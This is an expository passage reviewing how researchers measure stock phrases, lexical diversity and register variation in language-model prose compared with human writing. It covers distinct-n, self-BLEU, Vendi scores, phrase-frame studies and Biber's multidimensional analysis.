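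A bundle analysis that counts all the answers to a prompt as one text finds no bundles in the fixed-answer model, because no sequence appears in the answers to more than one prompt. In the fixed-frame model, it finds the same opening in the answers to all 100 prompts. If the analysis counted each answer as a separate text, every sequence in the fixed-answer model's output would count as a bundle.

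The table lists this alongside some measures from machine learning, which the rest of the section explains. "Within" means all 16 answers to one prompt, and "across" means one answer from each prompt.

| | Fixed-answer, within | Fixed-frame, within | Fixed-answer, across | Fixed-frame, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of openings | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
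| Self-repetition | 7.3 | 4.1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Self-BLEU | 1 | low | near 0 | low |
| Embedding distance | 0 | above 0 | high | high |
| Vendi score (embeddings) | 1 | above 1 | high | high |

Pooling can also hide whether a model varies its openings within a prompt or only between prompts. One model might choose at random among eight openings for every prompt, while another uses the same eight but always begins its responses to a given prompt the same way. If each opening is equally common overall, both models have a pooled entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy within a prompt is 3 bits for the first model and 0 for the second, so a study should report both pooled and within-prompt entropy.

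### The measures used in machine learning

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. A 100-word answer contains 97 four-word sequences, and only four of them lie wholly inside the fixed-frame model's seven-word opening. Repeating that opening in every answer therefore lowers distinct-4 only from 1.00 to 0.96.

Kirk and colleagues found that, on summaries of Reddit posts, their RLHF model had much lower within-prompt diversity than the SFT model, by both sequence counts and embeddings. The gap across prompts was much smaller, but they take even that as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style regardless of the prompt. The invented example suggests that a small gap in a measure like distinct-n is compatible with a very large rise in the use of a few phrases, though it doesn't show that such a rise occurred in their model.

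Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because writers run out of new words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divide the number of different items *N* by the number to expect if a writer drew all *C* items at random from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely ones:

EAD = *N* ÷ (*V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1) ÷ *V*)ᶜ])

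In one test, two dialogue systems had the same distinct score, 2.35, but one wrote longer replies. That system had a higher EAD score, 5.23 against 4.80, and human judges also rated it more diverse. Across ten systems, EAD correlated with human ratings only slightly better than distinct did, at 0.70 against 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 against 0.56 on another.

The correction matters most for large pools of text. For sixteen answers of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000, it raises the score by less than 2%. It also assumes that all words are equally likely, which is far from true of real text, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter data. On the two invented models, EAD has the same weakness as distinct-n because it still averages over the whole text.

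Self-BLEU compares a model's outputs with one another, using a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) scores each text against all the others at once, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) averages over pairs, so their values aren't interchangeable. Self-BLEU detects the fixed-answer model only if the researcher compares answers to the same prompt. Across prompts, its values vary little. In the 2024 paper's test on summaries of 500 news articles, it ranged from 0 to 0.047 for six models and was 0 for the human summaries.

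The self-repetition score is the measure most similar to a bundle count. For each four-word sequence in a text, a program counts the other texts that contain it. It then adds up these counts, adds one and takes the logarithm. The score is the average over all texts. Across prompts, it is 0 for the fixed-answer model and 6.0 for the fixed-frame model, the clearest separation of any machine-learning measure in the table. However, it has no frequency cut-off and no human baseline, so "at the end of" counts as much as a phrase peculiar to chatbots. Because the counts are added together, the same score can also come from one phrase that appears in every text or from many phrases that each appear in a few.

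A quick alternative is to compress all the outputs together with gzip, since repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* finds that this compression ratio correlates well with most other measures of repeated wording, and recommends reporting it with self-repetition and self-BLEU. The paper divides the original size by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition. *SPA* (2026), which uses the same set of measures, describes lower values as more redundant, so readers need to check which direction a paper uses. Compressing the sequence of parts of speech instead of the words can reveal repeated grammatical patterns even when the words change.

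Length distorts nearly all of these scores. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, human news articles averaging 452 words had a self-repetition score of 6.2, while human summaries averaging 52 words scored 3.8. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models. They suspect that the measures work better on short outputs and that RLHF models' longer answers confound the comparison. *SPA* discards texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. This makes the scores comparable, but cutting chatbot answers this way would keep every stock opening and remove most stock endings.

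Type-token measures divide the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. The moving-average version, which Kendro and colleagues used, averages this ratio over every fifty-word stretch, so it depends much less on text length. It can't distinguish the two invented models, because neither has to repeat words within an answer.

Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings, and the score is one minus the average similarity between pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, calculate the score separately for each prompt and find that it can fall while the variety of wording holds steady or rises. Within a prompt, the fixed-answer model gets a low score. Across prompts, both models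 score high because their answers are about different subjects, and a shared opening hardly lowers the score.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number. It starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of *n* answers, divides it by *n* and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and can therefore stand in for the shares in the entropy formula:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

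The Vendi score is 1 if all *n* answers are identical and *n* if they are completely dissimilar. Average distance levels off as variety grows. With two, four and eight equally common and completely dissimilar groups of answers, it is about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. Karouzos and colleagues note that when both measures use the same embeddings, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

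*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places the Vendi score in a family of measures that mostly amount to an effective number of distinct items. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function, which determines what counts as distinct. If a researcher set the similarity of two answers to 1 when they open with the same frame and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues would equal the shares of the frames. The Vendi score for the 1,000 answers would then be 8 in the even case and 2.6 in the uneven one, the same as the effective number from a plain count.

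## Do tuned models use more stock phrases than human writers?

Tuned models use a few phrases dozens of times as often as people do, but their writing doesn't always contain more lexical bundles overall, because many other phrases can become rarer. The studies also count different things, from three-word sequences to grammatical patterns, and compare models with different groups of writers, from students to journalists.

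### ChatGPT and student essays

In *Does ChatGPT argue like students?*, Jiang and Hyland (2024) compared three-word bundles in argumentative essays by ChatGPT and by British students. Each corpus has 145 essays, with 72,819 words from ChatGPT and 78,060 from the students, so corpus size shouldn't matter much. ChatGPT used bundles less often, and its bundles had a higher type/token ratio (the number of different bundles divided by their total occurrences). Jiang and Hyland take this to suggest that ChatGPT's bundles are "more rigid and formulaic".

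That doesn't follow, because a higher ratio of different bundles to total occurrences means less repetition. Suppose one set of essays contains 60 different bundles that occur 600 times in total, and another contains 100 that occur 2,000 times. Like the ChatGPT essays, the first set has fewer different bundles and a higher ratio (0.10 against 0.05), but it uses each bundle 10 times on average, while the second uses each 20 times. As with the fillers of a slot, the ratio also depends on the number of occurrences, so it is a poor measure of rigidity whether it is high or low.

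ChatGPT's bundles could still be rigid in another sense. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) summarises five studies of the same essays. ChatGPT often relied on additive transitions like "in addition" and on phrases that label a stage of the essay, like "this essay will", and it rarely reformulated a point for the reader. This suggests that its bundles serve a narrow range of functions. To find out whether their wording is rigid, a researcher would need to measure the entropy of the slots in its phrase frames, or the share of all bundle occurrences that come from its most common bundles.

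It is also unclear whether the essays are independent. The published prompt tells ChatGPT to "write 16 argumentative essays" on a topic, yet Hyland reports that ChatGPT generated each essay independently. If it wrote all 16 in one conversation, the earlier essays were part of the context for the later ones, and it might have repeated or avoided their phrasing. At 16 essays per prompt, the whole corpus would come from about nine prompts, so a bundle could appear in many essays but in responses to only a few prompts. The wording of the prompt is also uncertain, since three of the papers give versions that address ChatGPT differently, as a "competent university-student writer", as "competent in academic writing" and as "an expert in academic writing".

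The largest differences are in how the essays express opinions and address the reader. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, searched both corpora for 140 markers of stance, and Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, searched for about 100 markers of engagement, such as questions to the reader and personal asides. They checked the hits by hand. These are the rates per 1,000 words:

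| | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, which express caution | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters, which express certainty | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mentions | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| All stance markers | 12.26 | 37.55 |
| Engagement markers | 5.40 | 16.99 |

ChatGPT referred to itself as the writer only 6 times in 145 essays, while the students referred to themselves 250 times. Many of these self-references are single words rather than bundles, but the bundle study also found far fewer stance bundles like "in my opinion" in the ChatGPT essays.

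The students may be an unusual baseline, however. They used far more stance markers than published research articles do, and Jiang and Hyland suspect that inexperience led some of them to overuse them. ChatGPT used fewer than the research articles, so the direction of the result holds for both baselines. But the threefold gap applies only to students, and the prompt specified "an expert in academic writing" rather than a student.

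Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025), in *More human than human?*, seem to have found the opposite of what the bundle study found. They compared 30 essays by undergraduates writing in their second language with essays ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics, using a new chat for each. After removing function words, they counted pairs of adjacent words. ChatGPT's twentieth most common pair occurred 15 times, as often as the students' most common pair, even though its essays were shorter, averaging 896 words to the students' 1,170.

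Most of ChatGPT's frequent pairs come from essay topics, like "vaccine hesitancy" (30 occurrences) and "fiscal austerity" (22). Since each essay had its own topic, these counts probably reflect repetition within one or two essays. "Crucial role" (19) and "essay explores" (18) are better candidates for stock phrases because they fit almost any topic. This study removed function words, so it could not find bundles like "at the end of", and its findings and Jiang and Hyland's could both be right.

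### Model continuations of human texts

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* describes two corpora that Jiří Milička, Anna Marklová and Václav Cvrček built to match existing human ones. For English, they took 500 texts in many genres from BE21, a corpus of British English from before ChatGPT, and had 13 models continue the first 500 words of each. They kept the remaining 1,500 or so words of each text as a human reference, so the models and the people were writing in the same genres and on the same subjects. Base models received only the text, while tuned models also received an instruction to continue it in the same style for at least five thousand words.

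The team ran most models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The English model corpus has about 27 million words and punctuation marks. The Czech corpus was built the same way from 676 texts and has 21.5 million. For the cleaned version of each corpus, the team removed preambles like "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style". This makes sense for comparing prose, but it also removes some of the most obvious stock phrases.

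"Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the English model text and 7 times per million in BE21. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the model text and not at all in BE21. That is once every 6,100 words of model text, or about one occurrence for every four continuations.

A zero in a human corpus doesn't mean that people never use the phrase. If the true human rate is λ per million words and the occurrences are independent, the probability of finding none in *N* million words is

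P(0) = e^(−λN)

BE21 has about a million words, so a phrase that people use 3 times per million words has about a 5% chance of not appearing in it. The human rate could therefore be as high as 3 per million, and the models would still use the phrase more than 50 times as often. Occurrences aren't fully independent, because someone who uses a phrase once may use it again a page later, so it is safer to count texts instead. A phrase that is missing from 500 texts could still occur in up to 0.6% of texts of that kind.

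Many ordinary phrases are also missing from a corpus of this size. A phrase that people use once per million words has a 37% chance of not appearing, so any long list of phrases "never used by humans" will include some that they do use. "A testament to the" is a convincing example because models use it so often.

The models use "testament to" more often than people do, and they also vary it less. In the model text, 73% of the occurrences of "testament to" are part of "a testament to the". BE21 has about seven occurrences of "testament to", none of them in the longer form. If people used the longer form in the same proportion as models do, the chance of finding none would be about one in ten thousand.

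Sampling error can't explain why the phrase is so rare in base models either. The continuations by the base version of Llama 3.1 405B total about 451,000 words and would contain about 74 occurrences at the rate for the whole corpus.

The difference looks even larger in Czech, partly because of a few outliers. The most common four-word sequence in the human corpus, "bez ohledu na to" ("regardless"), occurs 14.7 times per million words. In the model corpus, "a to je to" ("and that is the") occurs 346 times per million. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 81% of those occurrences, because the Gemini models handled Czech poorly and sometimes fell into loops. Without that model, the rate is about 78 per million, still five times the rate of the most common human sequence. Another frequent sequence, "proti" ("against") repeated four times, comes from a single text in which Gemini 1.5 Pro fell into a loop.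 Even the weakest dispersion rule would have excluded it.

"Ať už jde o" ("whether it is about") is a better example of a phrase that several models use often. It occurs 178 times per million words in GPT-4 Turbo's Czech, 144 in DeepSeek's and 113 in that of two Claude models. "Je důležité si uvědomit" ("it is important to realise") occurs 71 times per million words across the whole model corpus.

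The human corpus in the Czech comparison is also a problem, because it probably contains more than the 676 source texts. Its counts imply about 10.9 million words, far more than those texts are likely to contain. It probably includes speech, since two of its three most common sequences are spellings of "I think that", one of them colloquial. The models continued only written texts, which may be why that phrase is not among their most common sequences.

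### Larger samples and fiction

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared 8 million words by various models with 8 million words by people. In the model text, 31% of four-word sequences repeated an earlier one (distinct-4 of 0.69), compared with 11% in the human text (0.89). "One of the most" occurred 348 times per million words in the model text and 109 times in the human text. That phrase is common in human writing, so models overuse ordinary phrases as well as those typical of chatbots, such as "a testament to the".

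Massaro drew the human texts at random and didn't match them to the models' prompts. If many of the model texts answer the same prompt, they will share names and subject matter, which lowers distinct-4 even if they contain no stock phrases. This affects the result for "one of the most" less, because the phrase can be used on any subject.

He also compared a memoir written by ChatGPT with an extract of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. "As an AI" occurs 110 times in the memoir, while the most common three-word sequence in the extract, "he could not", occurs 22 times. One text by each author is weak evidence, and an AI's memoir is likely to contain "as an AI" because of its subject. But the memoir also contains "despite these challenges" 16 times, which its subject does not explain.

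Models can differ greatly in how repetitive their fiction is. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the most common four-word opening began 2.7–4.4% of the median model's stories and 22% of the most repetitive model's. Reviewers judged 94% of 80 of the most common English and Spanish openings to be "slop", and the rest were conventions like "once upon a time". These figures measure concentration and the reviewers' taste, but they don't include a human rate. *Antislop* (2025) found "heart hammered ribs" (with function words removed) 1,192 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human text.

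The prompt can also have a large effect. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares two datasets of children's stories that models wrote using different prompting methods. In the older dataset, TinyStories, 59% of the stories contain "once upon a time". The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of the stories. The prompts may not explain the whole difference, but a researcher who used only TinyStories would greatly overestimate how repetitive model fiction has to be.

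### "Not X but Y"

The newest models appear mostly in studies of a single phrase frame. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Federico Boggia counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence version "Not X. Y" in texts by three sizes of Claude and in human texts of seven genres. These are the rates per 10,000 words:

| | Human | Claude | Ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
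| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Human rates differ more than tenfold between genres, so a single ratio for all writing would mean little. Boggia concludes that the models overuse the figure in speeches and underuse it in informal answers. He acknowledges that neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches are also by people like Lincoln and Jefferson, so some of the difference may be due to when they were written.

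The underuse is doubtful for another reason. Boggia tested an Italian version of his search pattern against hand-labelled examples. In model text, 82% of its matches were correct, but in human text only 17% were, because people often use the same words for an ordinary contrast. If the English pattern has the same accuracy, the rates of genuine cases in informal answers would be nearly the same, at about 1.4 per 10,000 words for people and 1.1 for Claude. The ratio for speeches would rise from about 2 to more than 10. These corrected figures are rough, since they ignore cases the pattern missed and rely on only 26 extracts of model text. But they suggest that a simple search can hide overuse by finding too many false examples in human writing.

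The evidence from Mandarin is stronger. Peng and colleagues collected 5,285 answers to their 1,061 prompts from five commercial models (GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen). The models used the Mandarin frame 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as the human texts, which were online answers, exam responses, student essays and role-play dialogue. The people were answering different prompts, which weakens the comparison. But the search of the human texts accepted more variants of the frame, which probably made the gap look smaller than it is.

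Peng and colleagues also examined whether each use was needed. A correction like "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps someone who has just upgraded the CPU, but is unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the CPU. They classified 52.8% of the models' uses as correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of the human ones, though the human figure is based on only 33 examples. Combined with the densities, these shares suggest that the models use unneeded corrections about 4 to 15 times as often as people do. The models also seem to use needed corrections more often, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 7.

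### Repeated grammatical patterns

A model can repeat a sentence pattern with different words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) therefore replaces each word with its part of speech before looking for repeated sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both have the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The paper calls such patterns syntactic templates and finds that models repeat them more than people do.

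*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) applied the method to model-written passages and to the human paragraphs the researchers had based the prompts on. Of the 50 most common templates in the model text, 15 were less frequent in the human paragraphs. The other 35 were not, so most of the models' most common patterns are common in human prose too. Some of the 15 differences could be due to chance, because the researchers chose the 50 templates for being frequent in the model text. A list taken from the human paragraphs would probably contain some patterns that the models use less.

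Full grammatical analysis can show which constructions are involved. Olga Zamaraeva, who later led the "rather than" study with a different team, studied news text with Flickinger and colleagues in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025). They used a detailed computer grammar of English to analyse opening paragraphs from *New York Times* articles and texts generated by six models. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues had produced the model texts in 2024 by giving the models each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph. The counts below are for 25,000 sentences.

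| Construction | Example | Journalists | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clause | "having tried that" | 1,736 | 1,116 |
| Added descriptive clause | "his critics, mostly unnamed" | 826 | 434 |
| Joined nouns without an article | "author and commentator" | 311 | 117 |
| Sentence starting with a conjunction | "But the observation suits him" | 939 | 2,076 |
| Relative clause | "a vote that many in Europe have seen as …" | 4,929 | 6,721 |
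| Question | "How do you stay safe?" | 268 | 428 |

The journalists used more of the compact descriptive constructions, while the models used more full clauses. The journalists also used the available constructions slightly more evenly, with an entropy of 3.34 compared with 3.22 to 3.28 for the models. But for grammatical classes of words, five of the six models had a higher entropy than the journalists.

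The study also compared twelve individual journalists, who differed more from one another than they typically did from a model. The models hardly differed from one another.

These results don't show an effect of tuning, however, because the four LLaMA models in the study are base models from 2023 and show much the same pattern as the other two. Tuned models may even differ from people in the opposite direction. In the news study, people used participial clauses more than the models did. But Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that language models used present participial clauses, as in "Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 2 to 5 times as often as people, and that the differences between models and people were largest for instruction-tuned models. The two studies used different genres and grammatical definitions, but the difference between base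 and tuned models could explain much of the conflict.

### Which phrases do models overuse?

The phrases with the best evidence of overuse are mostly used to describe something as important or impressive. "A testament to the", "one of the most" and "crucial role" come from three different studies, and "it is important to realise" is common in the models' Czech. These phrases fit almost any subject, so they can easily recur across prompts. Phrases used to introduce what a text will do, like "this essay will", are also common in both studies of ChatGPT essays, though requests like "write an academic essay" tend to elicit them.

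The evidence on linking words is mixed. Hyland found many additive transitions in ChatGPT's essays, but Boggia found fewer neutral connectives in Claude's speeches than in human ones (1.5 against 7.5 per 10,000 words). The studies differ in genre, model and list of connectives, so they don't yet support a general claim that tuned models overuse linking words.

How often "not X but Y" appears also depends on the model. The five commercial models used the Mandarin frame much more than people did, but most of the open checkpoints in the same paper used it less. Even if every stage of tuning makes a frame more common, a model that rarely used it before tuning can still use it less than people do. Someone who compared only the finished model with people would then miss the increase.

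Models seem to underuse mainly phrases that express a personal opinion or address the reader, like "in my opinion". Biber and Barbieri put "it is important to" in the same class, stance bundles, so it would be misleading to say that models underuse stance bundles in general. A model could use impersonal judgments of importance more often than people do and personal opinions less often, and a total for all stance bundles would hide both differences. The evidence for underuse is also narrower than the evidence for overuse, because it comes from one set of essays in which GPT-4 was not asked for its own opinion.

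## Does tuned prose collapse into a single human register?

Tuned models tend towards a noun-heavy, impersonal style, even in letters and conversations, where people use a quite different style. But models usually still vary their style by genre, though less than people do, and the style they share doesn't match any single human register, so "collapse" is too strong a word. Most of the evidence comes from multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in 1988 to place texts on a few scales according to their grammar.

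### From grammatical features to a score

Many registers share a feature such as the past tense, so no single feature can identify a register. Biber therefore counted 67 grammatical features in texts from 23 registers and looked for groups of features that tend to occur together. Berber Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the usual procedure:

1. A program counts each feature in each text and converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words.
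2. It turns each rate into a z-score, which is the text's rate minus the average rate, divided by the standard deviation. This gives rare features as much weight as common ones.
3. A statistical method called factor analysis finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together. A feature's loading shows how closely it follows its group, and is negative if the feature becomes rarer as the others become more common.
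4. Researchers read texts from both ends of each scale, work out what the features do there, and name the dimension.
5. A text's score on a dimension is the sum of the z-scores of features with positive loadings, minus the sum for features with negative loadings.

Biber found six main dimensions:

| | High score | Low score | Some features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, "you", verbs like "think" |
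| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses, nominalisations |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | Infinitives, "will", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words like "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | "That" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" |

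Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development".

The first dimension separates sentences like "I don't think you'll need it" from sentences like "The committee's report recommended a substantial cut in expenditure". Contractions have a loading of 0.90 and nouns −0.80, so the z-score for contractions is added to a text's score and the z-score for nouns is subtracted. Suppose texts average 15 contractions per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 20, and 180 nouns, with a standard deviation of 40. An email with 55 contractions and 140 nouns has z-scores of 2 and −1, which raise its score by 2 − (−1) = 3. A report with no contractions and 260 nouns has z-scores of −0.75 and 2, which lower its score by 2.75. The full score uses 28 features.

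"Informational" describes a text's grammar, such as its heavy use of nouns, so an informational text could easily convey little. Massaro argues that model prose conveys fewer ideas per word than human prose because it repeats phrases.

Biber's texts are decades old, but the first dimension seems to hold for newer ones. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same contrast between web registers, with discussion forums towards one end and encyclopedia articles towards the other. Some of the other dimensions merged in that analysis.

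### What would count as a collapse?

These invented scores on the first dimension show two ways in which a model could differ from people:

| | Fiction | News | Academic prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | −5 | −15 | −5 |
| Shifted model | 0 | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Collapsed model | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The shifted model is more informational than human writing in every genre, but its genres are as far apart as the human ones. The collapsed model writes every genre in the same way, yet its average equals the human average, so comparing averages would not reveal the collapse.

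Ratios of model to human rates can mislead too. If people use 10 nominalisations per 1,000 words in fiction and 40 in academic prose, a model that doubles both rates uses 20 and 80. It overuses nominalisations in both genres, but the gap between them grows from 30 to 60. A model could also keep its genres apart while making the texts within each genre more alike.

### A benchmark for style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied multidimensional analysis to AI Brown, their corpus of model continuations of human texts, and to its Czech counterpart. They tested 16 models at various settings. For each dimension, they calculated

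benchmark score = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ SE

where SE is the standard error of the shift between the first and second parts of the same human texts. The baseline is needed because people also change style partway through a text. On the first dimension, for example, the second parts of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on average. An overall score combines the dimensions by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

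In English, most models made the texts more informational, more explicit in reference and less abstract. The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent. Models reproduced the narrative and sixth dimensions well.

Base models often did better than tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored best overall, and its shift was about as large as the one between the two parts of a human text. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, did very well on explicit reference, where most others failed. Milička and colleagues suggest this is because it had no instruction tuning and is the last of these models trained without text from earlier language models. Newer and larger models didn't necessarily do better, and temperature had no systematic effect.

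Like log-likelihood, the benchmark score grows with the size of the corpus even when the shift doesn't, because the formula divides by a standard error rather than a standard deviation. Suppose the shift between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 10 points across 500 texts. The standard error is 10 ÷ √500, or about 0.45, so a model that moves texts by an average of 4.5 points scores about 10. With 2,000 texts, the same model would score about 20. The benchmark is therefore better for ranking models on one corpus than for comparing corpora.

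In Czech, the best overall score, by Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about as bad as the worst scores in English. The Czech corpus has more texts (676 rather than 500), and its analysis has more dimensions (eight rather than six). If the shifts were otherwise equal, these differences would raise the overall score by about a third. That is too little to explain the whole gap, so models probably imitate Czech styles less well than English ones.

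The benchmark compares averages, so it can't detect a collapse. For that, Milička and colleagues plotted individual texts for a few models, with varied results:

- The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed on some texts, which crowd together at about −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth. This does look like a collapse, but only for part of the corpus.
- The chat version of GPT-3.5 differed from the version that simply continues text mostly in fiction, while press and academic texts stayed roughly where they were. Milička and colleagues describe fiction, which usually lies at the opposite pole from informational genres, as "even more skewed". If that means it moved further away from them, the genres became less alike.
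- The long system prompt that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT, which gives the model standing instructions, moved GPT-3.5's texts a long way from those it wrote with a short prompt. The shift was fairly uniform across genres, so the genres stayed distinct.

### Grammar before and after tuning

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that tuning increases the shift. It is also the source of Carnegie Mellon's figures for participial clauses. The researchers collected 12,000 human texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and film or television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the next 500 words by the human author. After removing refusals and unusable answers, they had complete sets for 8,290 texts.

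The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The tuned models overused participial clauses and used nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. GPT-4o differed most, with 5.3 times as many participial clauses as people. It also joined phrases with words like "and" 1.9 times as often, but used passives without a named agent only about half as often. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates on most features, and size made little difference.

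A classifier that added up the features distinguished tuned models from people with at least about 93% accuracy, compared with only about 75% for base models. Instruction tuning usually includes both SFT and preference tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the change.

These ratios combine all genres, so they show that the prose shifted but not that it collapsed into one register. The vocabulary results give more reason to suspect a collapse. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, at 155 times the human rate. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but odd in a news report or academic article. Using the vocabulary of fiction in other genres would make those genres more alike, but a rate for the whole corpus can't show how evenly the words are spread across genres.

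Base models don't fully match human writing either. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares 24 features of style in 13 base and tuned models with human rates. On average, 19.9 of the features differ by more than 10%, and the tuned models diverge no less widely than the base models. But 10% is a low threshold, since human genres often differ by far more, and counting features treats a 15% difference the same as a fivefold one. Base models could diverge on as many features as tuned models but by much smaller amounts, which would fit the results for Llama. The figures also measure distance from human rates, not the loss of differences between genres, despite the word "collapse" in the title.

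### Do genres become more alike?

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested this directly with student essays and encyclopedia entries. They took 50 human texts of each type and had ChatGPT-3.5 write on the same topics, using two sets of prompts. They first combined the rates of 27 function words, such as "the" and "not", into two scales.

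Their test statistics can be converted into the chance that a random essay and a random entry fall in the expected order on a scale. A chance of 50% would mean no consistent difference between essays and entries, and 100% would mean no overlap.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 98% | 92–94% |
| ChatGPT, asked to "pretend to be a college student" or write an "encyclopedia page" | 52% | 60% |
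| ChatGPT, asked for a "college argumentative essay" or a "Wikipedia article" | 93% | 59% |

On the first scale, the difference between genres almost disappeared with one set of prompts and nearly reached the human level with the other. However, two groups of texts can be well separated, with little overlap, and still be close together. Dentella and colleagues conclude that human texts varied more between genres than model texts did with either set of prompts.

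In a multidimensional analysis with 20 features, human essays differed clearly from human encyclopedia entries on a dimension of information density, while both types of ChatGPT text resembled the entries. On this dimension, ChatGPT's text lost the difference between genres. But the analysis used only the texts from the "pretend to be a college student" set, which had shown almost no difference on the first function-word scale. The other set might have given a milder result.

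Berber Sardinha reports a broader comparison of 500 example texts from English textbooks, in 16 registers, with 500 counterparts by ChatGPT-3.5. The human texts in personal registers used many contractions, first-person pronouns and expressions of attitude. ChatGPT's versions were more impersonal in nearly every register. One of its informal letters, for example, calls zoos "a nuanced amalgamation of pros and cons". The difference was small in essays, reports and CVs, where people also write impersonally. The registers therefore seem to have moved closer together, because the personal ones changed most.

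Berber Sardinha attributes the models' poor grasp of how registers differ to training on text that isn't labelled by register. But base models also learn from unlabelled text, and they often match the style of a human text better than tuned models do when continuing it. Missing labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison isn't exact, because the base models had 500 words of human writing to follow, while ChatGPT had only a task description it had generated from the textbook example.

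The loss can also be limited to particular genres. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) compares 100 passages by ChatGPT with 100 by people, covering journal articles and textbooks in biology and history. ChatGPT reproduced the patterns of journal articles fairly well, but its biology textbook passages often resembled journal articles too.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, the best source on newer models. They argue that asking a model to continue a long human text mostly tests its pretraining, because the text already displays the register's patterns. Their prompts instead described a situation, including who was speaking and about what. The models wrote conversations, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, stories and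 news reports.

To compare all 67 features at once, they used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A formula converts the features of any two texts into a similarity, and then

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

MMD² is close to zero if the two sets of texts come from the same distribution. It stayed below about 0.0025 for two random samples of human texts. All seven models exceeded this in all five registers, and adding up to three human examples to the prompt didn't bring any of them within the human range. Conversation was among the hardest registers for the models to match, and every model's conversations were less involved than real ones. Participial clauses and nominalisations were again more common than in human text, except in Qwen's stories.

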